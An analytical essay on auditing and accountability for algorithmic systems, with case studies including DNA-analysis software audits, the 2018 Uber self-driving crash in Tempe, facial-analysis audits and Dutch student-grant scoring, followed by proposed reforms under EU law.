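Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often reassure people without informing them. In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can't sit in on every lesson at a school, for example, so they check whether the school has a system for monitoring them. The school learns to produce the paperwork the auditors need, and parents get a reassuring report without learning whether the teaching has improved. Verma and colleagues quote Power's earlier description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". After a scandal, people tend to demand stricter audits instead of asking whether auditing works.

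Michael Power thought audits could go wrong in two ways. A school, for example, may set up an office to deal with the auditors while the teachers carry on as before. Or the teachers may change how they work, but to suit the audit more than the pupils.

The first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act fit this account quite well, since auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks. The pollution audits in Gujarat fit it less well. Auditors there had been reporting false readings on a large scale, but they became much more truthful once researchers changed who paid them and re-checked their work. So audits may become rituals because of bad incentives rather than anything inherent in auditing.

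### Audit-washing

Power's critique applies even when everyone acts in good faith. Goodman and Trehu worry more about how companies can use a weak audit. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, they use "audit-washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", for cases in which an inadequate audit gives false assurance that a company is complying with laws or norms.

One example is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the Federal Trade Commission. It suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the same period, in some cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Assessments of this type compare a company with its own goals, so it can do well on one and still break the law.

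Their longest example, a different kind of failure, is the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. In their final report, in July 2020, the auditors wrote that Facebook's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump represented "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all. Rashad Robinson, who led the campaign group Color of Change, said the audit was "a road map without a vehicle" unless Facebook acted on it.

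These auditors were critical of Facebook. It made some changes, including hiring a senior official for civil rights, but it chose which recommendations to accept. A more independent or skilful auditor would have faced the same problem.

### DNA audits that set no limits

American crime laboratories are a good test of both critiques because they have a detailed audit standard and courts can exclude their evidence if it is bad. Jin and colleagues studied audits of STRmix, a program that its makers say 91 US laboratories use to analyse DNA from crime scenes. Samples from crime scenes often contain DNA from several people. The program calculates how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if someone else did. An analyst must first estimate how many people contributed, and a wrong estimate can distort the result.

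Each laboratory must audit the program before using it in criminal cases. A standard for these audits, ASB 018, has existed since 2020. Jin and colleagues think its main purpose is to make laboratories find out which kinds of sample the program handles badly and stop using it on them. They read five audit reports, more than 280 pages in all, and concluded that every audit could count as compliant, although none limited the kinds of sample the laboratory would analyse with the program.

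The laboratories had found errors. The Maryland State Police reported false positive rates of up to 1.3 percent and false negative rates of up to 16 percent. At a false positive rate of 1.3 percent, 13 of every 1,000 comparisons with people who had not contributed to the sample would wrongly link them to it. The laboratory concluded that the program had performed "as expected", but it had never stated what error rate would be too high.

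In a 2021 audit, New York City's medical examiner called some errors "not unexpected". The office wrote that a trained analyst would recognise and correct certain odd results, but it didn't test whether analysts do. In the same audit, analysts had underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person DNA mixtures. The office treats weak results in either direction as inconclusive, which filters out some errors, but a strong false positive could still reach a jury.

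The standard's wording permits all this. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of misjudging the number of contributors, but they can do both without setting a threshold. The standard refers to "limitations" but doesn't define the word or require laboratories to list any.

In two federal cases, judges excluded the results of such software because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory's own audit had established. In another, the judge counted compliance with published standards, including ASB 018, in favour of admitting the evidence. A laboratory that never sets a limit therefore gives defence lawyers fewer grounds to challenge its results, and may still get credit for meeting the standard.

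Power's critique applies only to the last stage of these audits. The laboratories ran real experiments and recorded real errors, which is more than a ritual, but they did not judge whether the program was good enough. The charge of audit-washing applies more to the judge's reasoning than to the laboratories. Only the Maryland report claimed to comply with the standard, and three of the five audits were finished before the standard existed. Jin and colleagues also read each requirement as permissively as they could, so a strict assessor might have failed some of the audits. Two of the five researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software. The sample is also small, because the public repository they used contained only five reports, out of probably around a hundred in the country.

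### Reviews of audits and audit tools

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on AI auditing from 2018 to 2022 and examined work by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and government bodies. Only some of the audits had led to what they considered accountability. Among academic audits of products, models and algorithms, about a third of the abstracts contained some form of the word "bias", but only 14 percent contained "accountability". Academic auditors rarely demanded a specific change, and the effect of their work was often unclear.

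They judged journalists' audits to have had the most impact. Work by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using an advertising tool for housing. It also contributed to the end of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that had favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigners and lawyers got results too. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained an injunction against algorithm-based welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. In Britain, the legal group Foxglove helped to end the use of an algorithm that sorted visa applications and to reverse exam grades set by another algorithm.

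The comparison with academics isn't quite fair, because Birhane and colleagues gathered academic papers systematically but chose the newsrooms and campaign groups partly for their prominence. An obscure local newspaper whose investigation changed nothing would have been left out. Still, the successful cases suggest that a court or regulator often has to take up the finding. Even HireVue, which had paid for its own audit, announced that it would drop facial analysis from its hiring assessments only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

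Birhane and colleagues concluded that an audit's effect depended more on the auditor's target and how they communicated the result than on who performed the audit or when. Auditors had more effect when they named a particular company and said what it should do.

Few of the tools auditors use help turn findings into consequences. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 tools, of which 194 were for setting or managing standards and 126 for analysing performance, but only 14 were for advocacy and two for communicating results (a few served more than one purpose). These counts are weak evidence of what auditors lack, since a campaigner may need a lawyer and a press contact more than new software. One of the 35 practitioners the researchers interviewed said auditors should put as much effort into designing "the consequences and penalties that accompany these audits". The practitioners also named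 lack of money as a barrier to having any impact.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe when an Uber test car hit her at 39 mph. The car's software was driving, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a detailed account of the crash based on the car's data, two cameras and Vasquez's phone records.

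The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. By the time it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid the crash. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking would only soften a collision, and to rely on the operator instead. The company had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

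Vasquez was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. A camera inside the car recorded this, and had presumably recorded her earlier trips too. Uber could have used such footage to catch distracted operators, but rarely checked it. In the eleven months to February 2018, its checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed footage of Vasquez. A few months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

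| Party | What the NTSB found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | She was watching her phone and failed to monitor the road | A guilty plea to endangerment in 2023 and three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | It assessed risks poorly, supervised operators badly and did too little to keep them alert | A settlement with the family and a ban on testing in Arizona, but no criminal charge |
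| Arizona | It oversaw testing insufficiently and had no safety-focused process for approving it | Recommendations from the NTSB |

The board also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, while impaired by drugs, as a contributing factor.

Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents and can only make recommendations. It can't punish anyone or assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. One argument for this separation is that companies may speak more openly to investigators who can't fine them, but it also means that another body has to build its own case.

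Prosecutors made their decision about Uber eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about the company's safety culture. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of March 4, 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) said it had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Jones Day (2019), a law firm, says the office gave no further explanation. Herzberg's family might have brought the facts about Uber's safety culture before a jury in a civil suit, but Uber settled with them soon after the crash, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal.

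Uber faced some consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its Tempe operation that May. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December, it used two operators per car, monitored their attention in real time, left Volvo's emergency braking on and drove no faster than 25 mph. These changes probably protected pedestrians more than a fine would have. But no court examined whether Uber's managers had been negligent, and in 2020 the company announced that it would sell its self-driving unit for $4 billion, as BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports.

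Public authorities changed less. Arizona still had no safety-focused approval process when the NTSB finished its report, 20 months after Herzberg's death. The board wanted federal regulators to require and evaluate safety self-assessments from companies testing self-driving cars. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* describes the existing self-assessments as voluntary and of very limited benefit, since the regulators don't evaluate them.

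### Does the nearest human absorb the blame?

Vasquez ended up in the role that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system often absorbs the blame for its failures and so protects the technology and its makers. The operator may have had little control over what happened, but was present when the engineers and managers whose decisions mattered were not. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

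In the Tempe case, Uber gave one person, Vasquez, the dull job of watching a system that usually worked. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a reliable machine. Yet the board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors. The site Visual Expert criticises this wording for putting the blame on Vasquez despite the board's own evidence about the company.

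Elish's argument can explain why Vasquez was the only person convicted, but it doesn't make her blameless. Vasquez had time to act. When the software first detected Herzberg, the car was 350 feet away and Vasquez had a clear line of sight. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 0.7 g would have needed about 200 feet to stop from 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez had been streaming the show for the entire trip, including 39 minutes on a public road, against a company rule she had learned in training.

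The operator doesn't always take all the blame. The Florida jury in the Benavides case held the driver mainly responsible but still ordered Tesla to pay more than $200 million. Cruise's car in San Francisco had no driver, and prosecutors pursued the company. Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate a pattern, so those cases can't show how often it occurs.

### Face-analysis software after an audit

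The best-known evidence that an audit can change products comes from a follow-up to *Gender Shades*, the 2018 study of facial analysis software. In that study, Buolamwini and Gebru named the three companies whose products they tested. In August 2018, about six months after it came out, Raji and Buolamwini retested those companies' products with the same photographs and added products from two more companies. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) reports the results. The table gives the share of darker-skinned women whose gender each product misidentified.

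| Company | First audit, 2017 | Second audit, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies from the first audit released new versions within seven months, and their error rates fell sharply. Amazon and Kairos, which were new to the second audit, did about as badly as the others had in 2017. This suggests that being named made a difference, but Raji and Buolamwini couldn't assign companies to the audit at random, and nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored a year earlier. The three companies may also have concentrated on the kind of photograph they expected auditors to use. Even so, a fall from 34.5 to 4.1 percent is hard to dismiss, and no regulator had ordered the companies to improve.

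### The Dutch student grants

In the Netherlands, audits led to payments to the people affected. Students who lived away from their parents could get a larger grant, and the student finance agency, DUO, checked for students who only pretended to have moved out. From 2012 it used a simple points system to help choose whom to investigate. The system gave higher risk scores to younger students, vocational students and those registered close to their parents' address. Inspectors then visited some of them at home, and students who failed the check had to repay money and could face a fine.

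In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that nearly all the accused students whom lawyers had represented in such cases had a migration background. The education minister stopped using the algorithm and ordered an investigation. The consultancy PwC and a nonprofit called Algorithm Audit examined the system. The system didn't use ethnicity, but students with a migration background more often had the characteristics that earned points, and DUO had no good evidence to justify relying on them. The minister apologised in March 2024. That November the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students.

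This success came slowly, since the system had run for eleven years before anyone outside examined it properly. The Dutch government was also unusually sensitive to the subject, because a cabinet had fallen in 2021 over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The same findings might have achieved less in a country without that history.

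### What the successes share

In both cases the auditors made clear whose software they had examined and reported a gap that anyone could understand. Microsoft could see that its software failed far more often on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men without debating what fairness means. The DNA laboratories had figures just as clear, but they hadn't decided in advance what counted as failure, so they could describe almost any result as expected.

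The organisation at fault could also fix the problem itself. IBM could retrain its model, and the Dutch government could repay the students because DUO still had records of whom it had penalised. Records could not help in this way in Tempe, where Herzberg had died and responsibility was divided among a company, an employee and a state.

Finally, the findings were made public, and the people who saw them had some power over the organisation. For the software companies, these were mainly customers and the press. For DUO, they were parliament and a minister accountable to it. Facebook's civil rights audit was also public, but its recommendations covered the whole company, and neither users nor civil rights groups could force Facebook to adopt them.

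Two cases can't prove that these conditions are enough, especially when people remember those cases because they worked. Publicity is also an unreliable substitute for a forum with formal powers. When Raji and Buolamwini published their results for Amazon in January 2019, the company disputed their method and kept selling its facial recognition software to the police. It suspended those sales only in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

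## Which reforms would tie records to consequences?

No forum had the power to make Amazon respond to the audit's findings. Most proposed reforms fix one or two of the steps between an event and a consequence. Archives and access rules are fairly cheap, but they mainly help people find problems. The EU's new product liability rules go further, because a company can lose in court for withholding its records.

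### Public archives of audit reports

Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one New York bias audit from their study because it disappeared from its website before they had saved it properly. They used an archiving service to make permanent copies of the others, and argue that audit laws should require central archives and standard formats. A city could let employers add new versions to an archive but not delete old ones. If the city also published a digital fingerprint (hash) of each file, anyone could detect a substitution.

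An archive would give outsiders access to audits. Raji and colleagues compare it to EDGAR, the US database where investors can look up who audited a company and read the report. They propose publishing AI audits, at least in summary, or releasing them to people with a good reason to see them. The evidence on whether publication improves behaviour is mixed. One study found that food businesses complied better when their inspection results were public, but others found no effect, and restaurant grading schemes in ten jurisdictions had inflated grades.

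Producing audit reports worth storing can be expensive, even though storing them costs little. The bigger problem is that an archive contains only what companies submit, so a New York employer that keeps its audit private today could keep it out of the archive too. The city would also need a register of the hiring tools in use, so that people could see which ones had no audit.

### Access and protection for outside auditors

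Raji and colleagues call lack of access the most serious weakness of AI auditing. In every other industry they surveyed, auditors could see confidential information. They cite the US government's facial recognition test as an example of a safe arrangement, in which companies run their own models through a special interface instead of handing them over.

Auditors can miss problems when the audited company arranges their access. A study of monitoring by the accounting firm PwC found that its audits had missed major violations, partly because managers screened the documents and interviews beforehand. In another study, patients at 205 English hospitals found the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. An outsider who tests a website from ordinary accounts is in effect making an unannounced visit, which is a good reason to protect such tests even when official auditors have better access.

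A "safe harbour" law would shield good-faith researchers from anti-hacking charges when they collect data from a website. It would cost the public very little. The main objection is that someone could claim to be a researcher in order to harvest personal data. The law could therefore require researchers to store data securely and not sell it. Raji and colleagues suggest that accredited auditors who break such rules should lose their credentials.

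### Appointing and disciplining auditors

Audit findings are more reliable when the audited company doesn't choose its own auditor. The energy company Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion while also paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Raji and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, which could set standards, discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. They would also have a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or pay auditors from a central fund.

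The Gujarat trial supports appointing and paying auditors independently, but only as part of a package of reforms. Research found that inspections by the US accounting board drove some weaker auditors out of the market. A board for AI would need public or industry funding, as well as experts whom companies also want to hire. Several studies found that tightening or loosening licensing requirements made no meaningful difference to the quality of accountants.

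Making auditors liable for careless work would give them another reason to be honest. The US Food and Drug Administration can already withdraw an auditor's accreditation if a supplier the auditor certified later causes an outbreak of foodborne illness. But an auditor who fears being sued may decline to reach any conclusion, as some accounting firms already do when the European Commission is investigating a platform. The rules would therefore have to penalise auditors for withholding a conclusion without good reason, as well as for giving false assurance.

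### Deadlines for answering findings

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform has one month to respond to its auditor's recommendations, but nobody has to rule on whether the response is good enough. Similarly, US law gives the Department of Transportation 90 days to tell the National Transportation Safety Board whether it will adopt a recommendation, with a timetable for adopting it or reasons for refusing.

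A deadline has more force if missing it has an automatic consequence. Under US accounting law, the oversight board keeps certain criticisms of an audit firm confidential for 12 months and publishes them if the firm hasn't fixed the problem by then. An AI regulator could copy this at little cost, but people already harmed by a fault might never learn of it if the company fixed it in time. It would be fairer to publish the finding at once and have the regulator rule on any refusal to act, although the regulator would need enough staff to do so.

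*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) instead proposes a reward for auditing, called "deference to audit". Courts would defer to an agency that had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, including 445 they classed as high-impact. One audit could support thousands of decisions, so the benefit might justify the work. However, deference would also reward agencies for meeting a weak standard, as suggested by the court ruling that gave credit for following the DNA-software standard.

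### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

Incident reports alert an oversight body to an event without waiting for an audit. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. They must report as soon as they establish that their system caused or probably caused the harm, and within deadlines that run from the day they learn of the incident.

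| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A rule like that would have been useful after the crash in Key Largo, where switching on the car's computer could have overwritten its data.

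The rule applies only to high-risk systems, and the main duties for those start in December 2027 at the earliest, so it will probably produce few reports before then. It also leaves out near misses. A provider might not recognise some harms, such as a benefit refusal caused by a misread payslip, as incidents. Like the US crash-reporting order, the rule relies on companies to report truthfully, and Cruise did not do so under that order.

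Reports from the public can fill some of these gaps. In research that Raji and colleagues review, complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results. But residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods complained less about problems such as bad streets, so a regulator that relied on complaints alone could overlook those residents. The AI Act lets anyone complain to the national authority, but people must first know that an AI system was involved.

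### When a company withholds evidence

Product liability law lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which is hard if the evidence is on the manufacturer's servers. The law firm CMS notes that a large share of respondents to a public consultation saw this burden of proof as an obstacle. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), eases this burden and classes software as a product.

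Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can request disclosure from the defendant. The defendant must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets and can order the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link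 is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The EU presumption doesn't depend on the company's motive, but American federal courts are more lenient towards a company that loses electronic data. A judge may tell jurors to assume that the data was unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of it. The judge in the Benavides case made no such finding about Tesla.

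When several companies share responsibility, the directive also lets a claimant hold them jointly liable and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a job applicant whom software rejected because of her age.

Much of the cost will fall on software makers. Januschewsky (2026), who was about to release an app, argues in the blog post *Neue Produkthaftung* that the directive matters more than the AI Act for small Austrian firms that build software. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

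### An injury from a care robot

Suppose a man buys a robot in 2027 to steady him when he stands up. He falls and breaks his hip, says the robot's arm pushed him, and claims €40,000. He has a hospital report, a photograph of a bruise on his shoulder, and a neighbour who saw the arm jerk. This evidence probably makes his claim plausible, so the court orders the manufacturer to disclose the motor log for the ten minutes around the fall.

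If the log shows that the robot's arm pushed much harder than its design allowed, the injured man can use it to prove the defect. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose the log, the court presumes a defect. A fall is a typical result of a robot pushing someone, so the court will probably presume causation as well. The manufacturer could still win with other evidence, such as a video of the man tripping over a rug.

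The next table uses invented probabilities to show how the presumptions change the manufacturer's incentives when the robot really was at fault.

| What happened to the log | Chance he wins without the presumptions | Chance he wins with them | Average payment with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer disclosed it | 90% | 90% | €36,000 |
| The manufacturer withheld it | 30% | 85% | €34,000 |
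| The robot never recorded one | 30% | 50% | €20,000 |

Withholding the log would save the manufacturer an average of €24,000 without the presumptions but only €2,000 with them, which is hardly worth the risk to its reputation. But a manufacturer whose robot never recorded a log still saves €16,000, because the court can order a company to disclose only evidence it has. The man could argue that failing to record a log broke a mandatory safety rule, but only if the law required a log and that requirement was meant to prevent such injuries. The disclosure rule therefore needs to be paired with a duty to record, or companies may find it cheaper to keep fewer logs.

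### Which countries have adopted the directive?

EU countries must adopt the rules by December 9, 2026. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith, reviewed the countries' progress in September.

| Stage in September 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
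| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Austria has since published a draft, but Januschewsky wrote on December 4 that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Other countries may also have acted since September.

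These delays matter because people generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until their country puts it into national law. Judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but an injured person in a country that is late could still find it harder to use the presumptions. The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. If a robot sold in November 2026 injures someone in 2030, the old rules apply.

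National laws will differ too. Finland and Sweden plan to drop the word "excessive" from the test for difficulties of proof, which would help claimants. Lanphear and colleagues, who write for lawyers defending companies, doubt that the directive allows this change and warn that claimants will sue in the most favourable country.

### Independent custody of crash data

A presumption can help a claimant win without the data, but it can't recover a lost file. A law could require cars that upload crash data to their manufacturer, as the Tesla in Key Largo did, to send the same file to an independent custodian. The custodian would keep it sealed until a court or an official investigator asked for it, so the file would still be available if the manufacturer lost its copy.

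Storage would be cheap. If six million crashes a year each produced a 100-megabyte file, they would fill 600,000 gigabytes. At five cents per gigabyte per month, storing that for a year would cost $360,000. Security and staff would cost much more. Drivers might also object to a central store of crash locations and videos, which police, insurers and thieves would want to search. Encryption could keep the custodian from reading the files, but someone would have to hold the keys. The custodian would also receive only the data that the car's software was set to save.

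### What aviation has besides recorders

Aviation already has a form of independent custody, in which official investigators, not the airline, take charge of the flight recorders after a serious accident. Under international rules, the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can take part in the investigation, as can the operator's home country. The investigators publish a report, and authorities that receive their recommendations must say what they will do about them. Regulators can then order every operator of that model to repair it or stop flying it.

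Pilots also report mistakes that didn't lead to an accident. In the United States, NASA collects these reports and removes the names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Investigators can therefore learn about problems that crash recorders would have missed.

Even this system fails if the regulator doesn't act firmly. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and data from its recorder soon pointed to an automated system that had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US regulator told airlines to revise their instructions to pilots but let the planes keep flying. Regulators around the world grounded the model only after a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

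A standing board for AI accidents could copy much of how the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates airliner crashes, and the NTSB already investigates some crashes involving automated driving. But airliners come in few models, each is registered, and crashes are rare enough to study one at a time. An AI board would have to choose a few cases from a huge number, and many of the systems involved would be unregistered. The board would be most useful for vehicles and robots, where one investigation could lead to repairs across a fleet.

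Aviation investigators also keep their work separate from blame, as the NTSB did in the Uber case. Engineers are more likely to admit a mistake if the admission won't appear in a lawsuit, but victims lose evidence they could have used in court. US rules reduce that loss by letting litigants use the investigators' factual reports, though not the board's conclusions. An AI board could likewise let litigants use its logs and measurements.

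Separating safety investigations from blame is also easier in aviation because victims don't depend on the investigations for compensation. On international flights, airlines must compensate for a passenger's death or injury up to roughly $200,000 per person, even if nobody proves fault. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car often has no such guarantee. If an AI board kept its findings out of court, victims would need liability rules at least as favourable to them as the EU's new ones. Otherwise, the board would protect companies but do little for injured people.

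### Should some systems be banned instead?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, argued in 2023 that governments rely too much on audits. An auditor usually checks how well a system works, not whether anyone should use it. Large companies can treat the paperwork as a routine expense, while researchers and affected communities do much of the work of finding harm. The institute prefers "bright-line rules", which forbid a practice outright. It also cites Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audited HireVue, as saying she would never agree to audit Facebook because its harms are too diffuse.

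There is a good case for banning a practice when no audit result could make it acceptable. Since February 2025, for example, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. If the law had required a bias audit instead, an employer could have published equal error rates for every group and kept monitoring its workers' faces.

But somebody still has to find out whether a company is breaking the ban. The AI Now Institute itself favours narrow inspections by regulators, such as the Australian competition authority's investigation of the travel website Trivago. Trivago advertised that it helped people find the cheapest hotel rates. Experts examined its algorithm, and the court found that the top offer was often not the cheapest, partly because the ranking took into account how much booking sites paid. The court ordered Trivago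 to pay a penalty of A$44.7 million. The investigation was in effect an algorithmic audit, and it succeeded because the standard was clear and a court could impose a penalty.

A general ban would also remove a system's beneficial uses. A hiring tool that discriminates at one company may be fairer than the recruiters it replaces at another. The German Marshall Fund describes audits as a flexible way to allow innovation while increasing accountability. Flexibility is less attractive when a mistake can kill someone, so a rule restricting cars' automated steering to suitable roads may be better than a yearly review of crashes.

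The claim that audits distract lawmakers from stronger rules is hard to test. New York City required audits of hiring tools but set no limit on their results, as the AI Now Institute might have predicted, but nobody knows whether the council would have passed a ban without the audit requirement. The EU put bans and record-keeping duties in the same act, so lawmakers can do both. However, EU lawmakers postponed the record-keeping duties for high-risk systems when the ban on emotion recognition at work was already in force.
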